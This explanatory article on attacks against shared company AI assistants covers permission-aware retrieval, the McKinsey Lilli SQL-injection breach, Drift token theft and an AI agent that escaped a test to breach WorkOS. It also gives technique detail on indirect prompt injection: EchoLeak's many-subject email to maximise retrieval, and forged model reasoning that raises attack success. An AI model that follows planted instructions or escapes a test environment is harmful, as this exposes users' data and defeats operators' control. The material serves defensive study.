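# Shared company AI assistants as attack targets: prompt injection, data exposure and access control

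## What a shared company assistant is and how it reaches company data

A shared company assistant, which vendors often sell as a "copilot", is an AI assistant that a company provides to many employees and connects to its internal systems. When an employee types a request in ordinary language, the assistant searches the mail, documents, chats and databases it can reach for relevant information and writes an answer. Many of these assistants can also take actions, such as sending an email or booking a meeting. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise are two of the best known. StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* (2026) reports that, according to Google, almost 90% of the Fortune 100 companies use Gemini Enterprise.

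Staff and attackers both value such an assistant largely because it gives them one way to reach data that used to sit in separate systems. It also reads some text that comes from people outside the company.

A shared company assistant combines data from several of a company's systems. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) describes a layer called Work IQ that combines mail, meetings, chats and files with business data from the company's Dynamics 365 programs, and that handles about 35,000 searches of company data a minute across all customers. An assistant confined to one application has narrower access. For example, a summary button in a help-desk program can read only support tickets. A consumer chatbot has no standing connection to an employer's files and works from its training, the web and whatever its user pastes in or links to. Microsoft sells one product, Cowork, for both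 personal and work accounts. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, the features are similar for both, but someone who signs in with a work account can also search the whole organization for files and people, post in the Teams chat program and work with files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents.

As of late 2026, these products do much more than answer questions. Microsoft's range includes Chat for quick questions, Cowork for whole workflows, and Autopilot, which began reaching early customers in November (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). An Autopilot agent can watch Teams channels and follow up on emails without a prompt, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026). Google announced a comparable Gemini agent in October. Its connections include Microsoft Office, Slack, the customer database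 Salesforce, the service-desk system ServiceNow and several data warehouses, according to StartupCafe.

An invented firm has 1,000 staff and 2 million documents. Dana works in sales and is allowed to read 40,000 of those documents, or 2%. An outside supplier sends her email. Sales and HR staff share the same assistant, so it reads email, documents, HR records and the customer database. It can also send messages. This setup is not unusual. Microsoft promotes Copilot with the example of a sales manager who uses it to check live customer records and support tickets.

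### The parts of the platform

The model is the component of the assistant that produces text. The software around it, called the platform, holds the data and carries out the actions.

| Part | What it does | At Dana's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to use a tool | A large language model from an AI developer |
| Orchestrating program | Runs each request: searches, assembles the model's input, calls the model, carries out tool calls | Ordinary software on the vendor's servers |
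| Search index | Holds company content in a form that allows fast search | Entries for documents and mailboxes |
| Connectors | Read from, or act in, other systems | Links to mail, HR records and the customer database |
| Stored credentials | Let the connectors sign in | Keys and access tokens for those systems |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions with every request | Rules on tone, a list of available tools |
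| Memory | Carries notes from one conversation to the next | Dana likes short summaries |
| Chat log | Records past questions and answers | Everything Dana has asked about prices |
| Tools | Functions that the model can request | Search, look up a customer, send a message |

The model is the easiest of these to replace. Copilot chooses among several makers' models for each task, and Spataro notes that employees may also pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves. JC's *Google Cloud apresenta o Gemini Agent* (2026) reports that Google treats the agent and its underlying model as separate choices. Google currently runs the agent on both its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude. A firm can therefore change models quickly and keep the same connectors, credentials and logs.

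Some connectors copy a source into the assistant's index, and others query it live. According to Google Cloud's guide to Gemini Enterprise connectors, copying can improve search but takes storage and time, while a live query stores nothing but may search less well. A copy can also be out of date. By default, Google's connectors fetch new and changed items every three hours, but these updates leave out deletions and group membership. A separate update covers group membership, and an administrator can schedule it anywhere from every 30 minutes to every seven days. If Dana leaves the sales team on a Monday and the firm updates membership weekly, the index may continue to treat her as a member for days.

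Microsoft makes the same distinction between "synced" and "federated" connectors. An administrator sets up a synced connector for the whole organization, using administrator credentials. With a federated connector, according to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, each user signs in to the outside system, and Copilot can read from it but not write to it. These live connectors are on by default. When Microsoft publishes a new one, administrators have seven days to review it, after which it becomes available to users unless an administrator has switched it off.

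Microsoft Copilot's memory now includes information that users did not choose to save. Microsoft introduced saved preferences in July 2025 and added learning from past chats in March 2026. By late October, Copilot was also learning from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026).

### One request, from question to answer

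Suppose Dana asks the assistant when the supplier will deliver the parts for a customer's order, and tells it to pass the date on to the account manager.

First, the firm's identity provider, which manages employee sign-ins, confirms that the user is Dana. Microsoft says in its description of Copilot's architecture that the assistant follows the same sign-in rules as the company's other Microsoft services, such as requiring a second proof of identity or a check on the device. From then on, the request includes Dana's identity.

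The next step is retrieval, which finds stored passages relevant to the request and places them in the model's input. The orchestrating program turns Dana's question into one or more searches, whose scope is configurable. *Work IQ* (Pialorsi, 2026) describes Microsoft's retrieval tool, where searches by default cover the index of mail, files and chats and can extend to live connectors and other outside sources. A developer can restrict a search to a single mail folder or document site, for example. Without a restriction, the search can use every source available to that agent.

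The search program then ranks what it finds, partly by matching words and partly by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes the same kind of list for the question and picks the stored passages whose lists are closest to it. Microsoft's documentation of the Copilot index gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers related words such as "excited" and "amazed", so it finds the email even if nobody wrote "praise". The same documentation describes one index for the whole organization, built from shared files, and another for each user that includes the user's mailbox, so the supplier's emails to Dana are in her index.

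Closeness in meaning has nothing to do with permission. A board paper on supplier prices may be the best match for Dana's question and still be none of her business. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the requirement as a set with two conditions:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

D is the whole collection, d a document, q the question, u the user and θ the cut-off for relevance. P is the access policy, which returns "permit" or "deny". Ordinary search checks only the first condition, relevance, so the platform has to add the second, permission. At Dana's firm, if matching documents were spread evenly over the collection, 49 of every 50 hits would be files that she may not open. Arceo and Narsing tested a shared index holding the data of several separate groups. Without the permission condition, between 98 and 100% of their probes returned another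 group's data. Filtering during the search keeps the results complete. Filtering afterwards is just as safe, but in a large collection forbidden documents fill much of the top of the ranking, so few permitted ones may be left.

The orchestrating program now assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce an answer. For Dana, this is the system prompt, some notes from memory, the conversation so far, her question, and the retrieved passages: two emails from the supplier, a page of the contract and an entry from the customer database. Microsoft's retrieval tool returns the passages as running text with citations for the model, and as a set of records for the application. The records include each item's link and sensitivity label (a tag such as "confidential"). The application's developer decides whether the label restricts anything after that.

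The model produces text from this context. The text may be the finished answer, or it may be a request to use a tool, which names the tool and fills in its inputs. The model cannot send a message itself. The orchestrating program reads the request, uses the credentials it holds to carry it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Arceo and Narsing write such a run as a sequence:

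i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

Each i is one pass through the model, each φ is a tool call, and each r is a response. The run ends when a pass produces no tool call, written ∅. Dana's request might take one pass to look up the order number, a second to send the account manager the date, and a third to write her answer.

Some products have a person approve certain actions. Cowork's email skill can compose, reply to, forward and send email, according to Microsoft's *Application card* for the product. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* states that Cowork "typically" pauses before it sends mail, posts a message or shares a document, and shows the user the full content for approval.

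In the last step, Copilot uses the company's data again to post-process the model's text, then returns it to the application, which shows Dana a formatted answer. The platform keeps the exchange in her chat history unless she deletes it.

### Identities and permissions

The policy P in the formula usually relies on access-control lists, which record who may read or change a given document. In Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources*, the list is a short field attached to the document that names the users or groups allowed to read it. The identity provider identifies the person searching, and the platform checks that identity against the list. When a Gemini Enterprise connector copies documents from a system such as SharePoint, it also copies their access-control lists, according to Google Cloud's security guidance for regulated industries.

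Under delegated access, the assistant acts with the permissions of the person who asked. When Dana searches, it can reach the 40,000 documents Dana can open, and when a colleague in HR searches, it can reach the documents that colleague can open. Microsoft says Copilot's data access is always limited in this way to what the signed-in user may see. How tight that limit is depends on the company's permissions in general. If a careless owner has shared a document with all 1,000 staff, the assistant can reach it for any of them.

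A service account is an identity that belongs to software and often has wider permissions than any one user. Connectors that copy whole systems tend to need one, because no single employee can read everything the index should cover. Copilot's connector to Google Drive, for example, requires a Google service account, according to @IT's *Microsoft IQは組織の形をなぞる エージェントは部門の壁を越えられるのか* (2026). The platform then has to apply each user's limits itself, and an administrator can get this wrong. In *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a poster on Google's developer forum described a small test in which a user who could not open a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, could read all of it through the assistant. The poster asked whether there was any way to pass the user's permissions on to the app's service account. This is one person's experience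 with a sample table, but it fits Google's instructions, which require the administrator to switch on access control for such a source and supply the access lists.

The newest agents have their own identities, as staff do. StartupCafe reports that Google's team agents can have their own account, mailbox, calendar and file storage. Each Microsoft Autopilot has its own entry in the company's identity system and a named person responsible for it, and TecnoAndroid adds that the system logs each agent's actions under its own name. Such agents can work when nobody has asked them to, so there may be no user whose permissions they could use.

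### Text from outside the company

Only employees can open the assistant, but outsiders can get text into the material it reads. Ravia, a researcher at Aim Labs, then the research department of the security firm Aim Security, made this point about Copilot in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). Copilot is closed to the public, but it searches mailboxes, and anyone can send mail to them. Outsiders can also get text to an assistant through shared documents, calendar invitations and support tickets.

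In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in content that the assistant later reads. This can work because the model receives the planted text in the same context as the user's request. Microsoft warns people who use Cowork with a personal account that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and asks them to watch its results closely. At Dana's firm, the supplier can write such text, and so can anyone who has broken into the supplier's mail account. Dana's question about the delivery date is enough to bring the email into the context, even if she never opens it.

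## Why the platform around the model concentrates risk

An attacker does not have to go through the model. The company's data, the keys to its other systems and the system prompt all sit in the platform, and someone who breaks into it can take or change them directly. The argument that this platform concentrates risk has four steps:

1. An assistant is useful to the extent that it can reach the company's data.
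2. To reach the data, the platform needs credentials, and it usually also keeps copied text and logs of conversations.
3. One platform holds all of these.
4. One breach of it can therefore yield what an attacker would once have had to gather from many systems.

All of this is roughly right, but a company can do without some of the copies and logs, and what an attacker can take depends heavily on which part of the platform they breach.

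### Reach, credentials, copies and logs

The consulting firm McKinsey launched its own assistant, Lilli, in 2023. McKinsey's *Kitti Lakner*, a profile of the associate partner who leads Lilli's development, describes it as combining more than 40 of the firm's knowledge sources and capabilities in a single platform. According to FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, 72% of the firm uses Lilli, and it handles over half a million prompts a month.

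An assistant can be useful with less access than those figures suggest. Dana's question about a delivery does not require HR files, and a colleague in HR rarely needs supplier contracts. Hardly any single request needs everything the assistant can reach. Its access is wide because one product serves many people with different needs, which saves the firm money and trouble. A firm could limit that access, for instance by running separate deployments.

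Credentials are harder to avoid storing. Even with a live connector, the platform holds some token of the employee's sign-in so that later requests can go through.

The platform doesn't have to store copied text, since connectors can query their sources live. Logs are partly optional too. One reason to keep them is to catch misuse, but *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system from the AI developer Anthropic that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. This removes the conversations stored by the model's supplier, but not the assistant's own chat history, which companies keep so that employees can return to old answers and newer memory features can learn from past chats.

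Such logs are worth stealing even on their own. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recounts how the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three Sears Home Services databases without passwords. They held 3.7 million transcripts from the company's customer chatbots and 1.4 million audio recordings, with names, home addresses and phone numbers. The case shows how much people tell a chatbot and how carelessly a company can store it, but it has no bearing on assistants' access to internal systems because these bots served customers.

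### What the platform stores and what it can fetch

Some of what an attacker can take is already in the platform. The rest is in other systems, and the attacker has to fetch it with the platform's credentials. At Dana's firm the possibilities look roughly like this:

| What the attacker gets into | What it yields | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own account | The 40,000 documents she may open, and her mail | Until the firm locks the account |
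| Search index | Copied text from up to 2 million documents, as of the last update | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Chat log | What all 1,000 staff have asked, and the answers | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Connector credentials | Current contents of the connected systems, as far as each credential's permissions go | Until someone revokes the credential |
| System prompt, with the power to change it | Influence over the answers that all staff get | Until someone notices and restores it |

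The index row is a maximum, because a firm that relies on live connectors has a smaller index and loses less if someone copies it. That firm still has to hold the credentials.

To see the effect of pooling, suppose that a firm has five systems, each with a 2% chance of a breach in any year. On average the firm loses 0.1 systems a year, and if the breaches are independent, its chance of losing all five in the same year is about three in a billion. Adding a platform that also has a 2% chance of a breach, and that holds copies of or full access to all five systems, roughly doubles the expected loss and raises the chance of losing all five in one year to about 2%.

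These invented numbers exaggerate the contrast because real breaches are seldom independent. An attacker who controls the firm's sign-in system already has a way into most of the five systems. But the expected loss doubles whether or not breaches are independent, because the platform gives attackers another way in and they can still break into each of the five directly.

### How an AI agent broke into Lilli

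The best-documented breach of a staff assistant's platform is the February 2026 breach of Lilli, McKinsey's assistant. It was a friendly attack by CodeWall, a security start-up that sells automated attack testing and whose only employee was its founder, Paul Price. He had an AI agent attack McKinsey's systems with no password and no inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent itself suggested McKinsey. In a fuller account to the technology news site The Stack, Price said he had asked a model for prominent organizations that publish rules for outside security researchers.

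On February 28 the agent found Lilli's technical documentation open to the public. The documentation listed over 200 endpoints, addresses where a program accepts requests from other software. Of these, 22 did not require a sign-in, and one of those recorded users' searches in Lilli's database.

That endpoint was vulnerable to SQL injection, a very old kind of flaw. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A safe program sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command. Lilli's developers had done this for the values that users supplied, but the program pasted the field name that came with each value straight into the command. Anyone who could send a request could therefore write part of the command by choosing the name. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that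 the usual protection covers values but not the names of columns and tables. Developers know how to fix this kind of flaw reliably, but there is no reliable fix yet for prompt injection.

The agent could not see the commands it was altering, but the database's error messages repeated the field names, and each message revealed more about the command's structure. After fifteen attempts, the agent was receiving live data. CodeWall says it could read and write the entire production database within two hours. Price said the model usage cost $20. The agent also found endpoints that returned records without checking whose they were, and it used this flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

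Lilli had been running for more than two years. Price told The Stack that neither McKinsey's own tools nor the outside testers it hired had found the vulnerability, and CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed it.

CodeWall then published these counts:

| Count | What CodeWall says it covers |
|---|---|
| 46.5 million | Chat messages, stored as readable text |
| 728,000 | Files, among them 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets |
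| 57,000 | User accounts |
| 3.68 million | Passages copied from documents so that Lilli could search them |
| 384,000 | AI assistants set up inside the platform |
| 95 | Prompt and model configurations, across 12 types of model |

McKinsey learned of the flaw on March 1 and closed all the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey (2026) said publicly on March 11 that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

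The two accounts seem contradictory because consultants mostly discuss clients. They can both be true if CodeWall's figures describe what its agent could have read. An agent can learn that a table has 46.5 million rows without reading any of them. BeyondMachines notes that independent analysts raised this doubt because CodeWall published no screenshots or working examples. D'Angelo accepts the general course of the attack but does not treat every count as proven. Another analyst, Edward Kiledjian, complained that CodeWall's post does not clearly distinguish having access to data from taking it, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. CodeWall was also looking for customers at the time. However, Price says that McKinsey's security team read and amended the post before publication, which would have given the team a chance to object to a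 wildly wrong number.

CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, so it probably just counted rows. A criminal with the same access would have had no reason to stop there. In its statement, McKinsey addressed what happened to client data but did not deny that an outsider could have read the messages.

### Were the files exposed, or only their names?

CodeWall's account of the breach is ambiguous about whether it exposed 728,000 files, though several reports state this as fact. CodeWall lists the files, says that "the filenames alone were sensitive" and mentions a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look. It does not say that the agent downloaded a file, or that the addresses worked without a sign-in.

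The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes the find as a list of file names. It quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the company stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". An unnamed person close to the company is a weak source for such a firm denial, but nothing CodeWall published contradicts it. The file names were exposed, but there is no good evidence that the files' contents were.

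File names alone can do harm, because they may reveal a client and a planned merger, but the copied passages matter more. To make Lilli's search work, McKinsey had cut its knowledge base into pieces and stored them. Jacky Wright, then its technology chief, told The Stack in early 2025 that the firm had processed "all of the firm's knowledge" in this way. CodeWall's 3.68 million passages are those pieces. McKinsey has spoken of more than 200,000 documents, which would make about 18 passages each, so the figure is at least plausible. If an outsider could read the passages, keeping the original documents safely elsewhere did little to protect their contents.

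CodeWall says the passages contained McKinsey's own research and methods. Files that consultants had uploaded for client work may have been exposed to a different extent. CodeWall reports that 1.1 million files passed through outside AI services, but doesn't make clear how many its agent could have opened.

### Why writable prompts matter

CodeWall's agent could both read and write to the database, which held Lilli's system prompts. If a platform fetches its system prompt from a database row for each request, whoever can edit that row can change the instructions behind every later answer. According to CodeWall, one database command, sent in one web request, would have been enough to change Lilli's prompts. The attacker would not have needed to alter Lilli's code, so no programmer would have reviewed the change. CodeWall does not report having edited any prompt.

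Editing the system prompt gives an attacker far more than planting an email would. A planted email affects only people whose questions lead the assistant to retrieve it, and it competes with the platform's real instructions. An edited system prompt replaces those instructions, in the part of the context that developers train models to follow most closely, and it reaches all of Lilli's 43,000 potential users. At Dana's firm, one added sentence could tilt every comparison of suppliers toward a particular company, while staff saw ordinary-looking answers in their own employer's tool.

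CodeWall suggests that an edited prompt could also have the model slip confidential details into text that consultants then paste into client documents, or could remove the rule against obeying instructions found in documents. Both seem realistic. CodeWall also suggests that an edited prompt could make Lilli ignore its access controls, but that would work only on a badly built platform, where the prompt alone enforces those controls. If the search program checks permissions before any text reaches the model, no change to the prompt can fetch a document that Dana isn't allowed to open.

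An attacker with write access to the database could defeat even a well-built permission check, because the access-control lists may be stored in the same database. If they are, the attacker could add an outsider to the list of permitted readers without manipulating the model. D'Angelo tells companies to check whether prompts, search settings and access-control data are stored as editable rows, and to manage them as carefully as code.

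CodeWall's assertion that an edited prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong as a general claim. Databases can record every change, and a company can compare the live prompt with an approved copy once an hour. Wharton recommends version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts, all of which software teams already use for code. A company could also store the prompts where the web application can read them but not write them. This should prevent edits in an attack like CodeWall's, which worked through the application's own access to the database.

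Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the break-in a set of classic application failures "that just happened to reach an AI system". That seems right about the method of entry, which did not depend on the model. But the consequences did depend on Lilli being an assistant. The same flaw in an expenses program would have exposed expense records, whereas here it gave access to years of conversations, the firm's research and the instructions Lilli followed when advising consultants.

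### Stolen connector tokens: Salesloft Drift

Lilli's database put only the data stored in it at risk, but six months earlier, in August 2025, thieves had used an AI product's credentials to fetch data from other companies' systems.

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Salesloft's customers connect Drift to their own systems, especially Salesforce. For each connection, Drift holds OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another without a password. An attacker whom Google tracks as UNC6395 stole these tokens. Salesforce accepted them as genuine, so the attacker could get in without tricking an employee or finding a flaw in Salesforce.

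Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attacker first counted the records in a victim's Salesforce system, then exported them in bulk, including user lists and support cases. The attacker then searched the stolen data for secrets such as passwords and keys to accounts with the cloud services Amazon Web Services and Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose. If so, the harm to a customer may have extended beyond its sales data, since a password in an old support case can open a system that was never connected to Drift.

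Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, some of which may have lost nothing. Salesloft held keys for hundreds of companies, so one theft put all of them at risk. Dana's firm would not see this concentration of risk by looking only at its own assistant.

On August 28 Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the platform as compromised. It also stressed that the attacker could have reached only mail accounts specifically connected to Drift. The permissions a customer grants therefore limit what a thief can fetch, even if the platform is compromised.

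Drift is a sales tool, not a staff assistant, and nothing in Google's account suggests that the attacker used Drift's model. The case is still relevant because a shared assistant's connectors rely on the same kind of stored credentials. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026) reports a similar breach at Klue, which sells market intelligence. In June 2026 Klue found that an intruder had used its connections to customers' systems to reach their Salesforce data. The victims included security companies. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion piece with a security vendor's outlook, describes breaches at the software companies Vercel and Composio that also began with stolen tokens. It says tokens appeal to attackers partly because they can keep working after the victim resets the password and because few security teams monitor what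 connected applications do.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In early October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into some of the company's internal systems while working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days without success, and its AI agents then found a way in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, in less than 12 hours.

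The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and messages in the workplace chat program Slack. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not access customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

This is evidence about connected software, and no published account says that Cathedral's agents tricked an assistant or broke into its platform. The case is relevant to shared assistants because they connect to the same sort of sales, HR and chat systems, and each new connection adds another supplier whose mistakes can matter. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious, according to Inc. Russia. He saw a gap in how Anthropic managed outside software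 and described such connections as a pressing problem for the whole industry. Anthropic objected that Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications and broken the program's rules by not disclosing all its activity.

Software written specifically for assistants also has flaws. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in products built around it. Developers had fixed the five that the researchers had made public by late November, but many of those reported privately were still unfixed. These findings come from controlled experiments, so they show which flaws an attacker might use, not how often attackers have used them.

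### One platform as one place to enforce rules

Pooling also helps defenders. If 1,000 employees search 2 million documents through one program, the firm can apply its permission rules once, monitor one stream of requests and revoke one set of keys. With forty separate tools, the firm would have to write forty sets of rules and would get some of them wrong.

The incidents partly support this. On August 20, 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked every active Drift token, which removed the dangerous connection for hundreds of customers at once, without each having to find it. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It then switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed repairs.

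Those successes relied on controls outside the platform that was breached. UNC6395 deleted the records of its queries in Salesforce, but Salesforce's logs survived, and customers could use them to find out what they had lost. Someone who had only broken into Drift could not reach those logs, because they were kept in Salesforce. Salesforce could also cancel the tokens itself. At McKinsey, by CodeWall's account, the messages, user accounts and system prompts were all in one database, and a single flaw let an attacker read and change them. Anyone who reads the database directly bypasses the permission checks in the search program.

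A central platform protects more if it replaces other ways into the systems behind it. Suppose again that the firm has five systems, each with a 2% chance of a breach a year, and that it now closes them to everything except the platform. If the platform's own chance of a breach is 0.5%, the expected loss falls from 0.1 systems a year to 0.025. On average, the firm loses less whenever the platform is harder to break into than the systems were, although any breach of the platform would still compromise all five. Most shared assistants do not replace the other ways in. Dana can still open her mail and the firm's documents in a browser, so the platform is an additional route for an attacker.

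Companies also have to act on the logs quickly. In early November 2026 the software company WorkOS confirmed that an AI agent had broken into an internal application used by its sales teams and taken customer data. The agent had escaped from a researcher's test. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the unauthorized requests. It has since blocked access from the internet to all the tools it develops for its own staff. The agent ran on ARTEX, a program for automated attacks that criminals and state-backed groups also use. In one case described by Microsoft, an attacker's agent went from searching public code for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

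For Dana's firm, the defensive case holds against a curious salesperson who asks the assistant about colleagues' pay, because one correctly enforced rule blocks that question for everyone. It holds against someone who has broken into the platform only if the firm keeps a copy of the logs elsewhere, can revoke the credentials from the connected systems, and has an alarm that acts within minutes.

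## How text in a retrieved document comes to direct the assistant

CodeWall's agent broke into Lilli's database and the Drift thieves used stolen keys, so neither had to influence a model. Someone who cannot break into a platform can still try to steer the assistant by getting text into the material it reads.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of this attack, indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the assistant's user plants the instructions. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a language model would be manipulated by the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves text from elsewhere, a stranger with no access to the application can write part of its input. They demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications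 of their own. They also noted that attackers may not need to script every step, because a model given only a goal could often work out the steps itself.

### Related attacks

People often use "prompt injection" for several different things, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Example at Dana's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone other than the user | The supplier's email contains an instruction to add a customer's prices to the answer |
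| Direct prompt injection | The user | An employee tries to make the assistant reveal its system prompt |
| Jailbreaking | Anyone who can get text to the model | An employee invents a story so that the model will write malware |
| Planting false information | Anyone who can get text into a source | The supplier's email gives a false delivery date |

The assistant's user is the attacker in direct injection but the victim in indirect injection. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues add in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that the indirect attack spreads with little effort, since one planted document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

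The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions of both. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety limits that developers trained into the model, while prompt injection exploits an application that joins trusted and untrusted text in one input. An attacker can combine the two but often doesn't need to. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough when the attacker wants something that the model would do anyway. Looking up a customer's prices and putting them in a message, for example, is ordinary office work that the assistant would do for Dana, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests is little help against such an attack.

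False information is a separate problem because it can do harm without containing an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it separately as "malicious data injection" and gives the example of an attacker who supplies the values for a financial transaction. If a supplier lies about a delivery date in an email, an assistant that treats the email purely as information will still repeat the lie. In practice, a false statement can have the same effect as an instruction. If an email announces that the supplier's bank account has changed, anyone who believes it will send the next payment to the new account.

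### How planted text reaches the model

Text planted by an attacker enters a store that the assistant searches. A search then brings the text into the context, and the model treats it as a request.

Getting text into the store is usually easy. The supplier only has to send Dana an email, and a file in a widely shared folder can reach many more people. The text can get in without anyone noticing it. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat could pick up instructions from a web page even when the person viewing the page couldn't see them. If the source is later deleted, the index may still keep its copy for a while.

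The permission check does not stop any of this, because it tests whether Dana may read a document, and she may read her own mail. The condition that P(u, d) equal "permit" depends on the user and the document but does not depend on who wrote the document.

For the second step, the attacker needs the planted passage to rank near the top for one of Dana's questions. A stranger has to guess what Dana will ask, but a supplier's email about the order is likely to closely match a question about the order. Ravia explains that a short email about one subject occupies a single point in embedding space, and only questions close to that point will retrieve it.

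An attacker can get around this by covering many subjects. The platform usually cuts a long document into passages and computes an embedding for each. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs made public in 2025, Ravia's team wrote one long email divided into parts. Each part had a heading on a common office subject, such as leave of absence or training new staff, and repeated the same instructions. A question about any of those subjects could then bring the instructions into the context. The team reports that this made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

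Some invented numbers show how much covering many subjects can help an attacker. Suppose a passage on one subject reaches the context for 2% of Dana's questions. Thirty such passages on thirty subjects could reach it for up to 60%, or fewer if the subjects overlap. An attacker with only one subject might still succeed by waiting. If each of Dana's questions had an independent 2% chance of retrieving the passage, the chance that at least one of 80 questions would retrieve it is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. But real questions are not independent, and Dana may never ask about the chosen subject. Covering many subjects protects the attacker against that and shortens the wait.

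Ravia's team also considered a subtler method that would exploit differences in how the embedding program and the model that writes the answer process text. In a test with an OpenAI embedding program, a passage with random misspellings scored as less similar to the original than two unrelated topics did to each other. The team expected the model to still understand the misspelled version. But they did not know which embedding program Copilot used, so they chose the list of office subjects instead.

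### Why the model treats planted text as a request

A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The platform adds role markers, which typically label the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and results from tools such as a search. Developers train models to follow instructions from the system prompt and the user, and to use tool results only as information.

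In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels. In ordinary conversations, the label and the style of the text nearly always agree. Text with the user label, for example, tends to look like a question or a request. A test that used real conversations therefore could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the style.

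Ye and colleagues therefore took web text that was not part of any conversation and put the same text under each of the five labels. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the label from the list of numbers that the model computes for every token at each of its layers. Only the label differed between copies, so the probe could learn only how the label affects the model's internal state.

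They then applied the probes to a real conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". The same text scored 83% when they removed every label and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. Sounding like reasoning had the same internal effect as the label for reasoning, and style outweighed the label when the two conflicted.

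In the most relevant test for a shared assistant, Ye and colleagues used 200 conversations and four open models. They put text written in a user's style under the label for tool results, roughly where an instruction in a retrieved email would appear. The text's "user" score stayed between 76 and 88%, depending on the model, and its "tool" score never reached 20%. If the label had determined the scores, the "user" score would have been nearly zero.

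These scores also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which stated that the command came from the user. Ye and colleagues grouped the trials by how strongly the model's internal state marked the command as the user's. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the role stated in the template.

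That result is a correlation. Stronger evidence that style causes the failure comes from a second attack, which added forged reasoning that imitated the model's private notes. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. In one forgery, the justification for a forbidden request was that the user was wearing a green shirt. When another model rewrote the forgeries in plain prose with the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On one model, replacing a single phrase typical of its reasoning, "The user", lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

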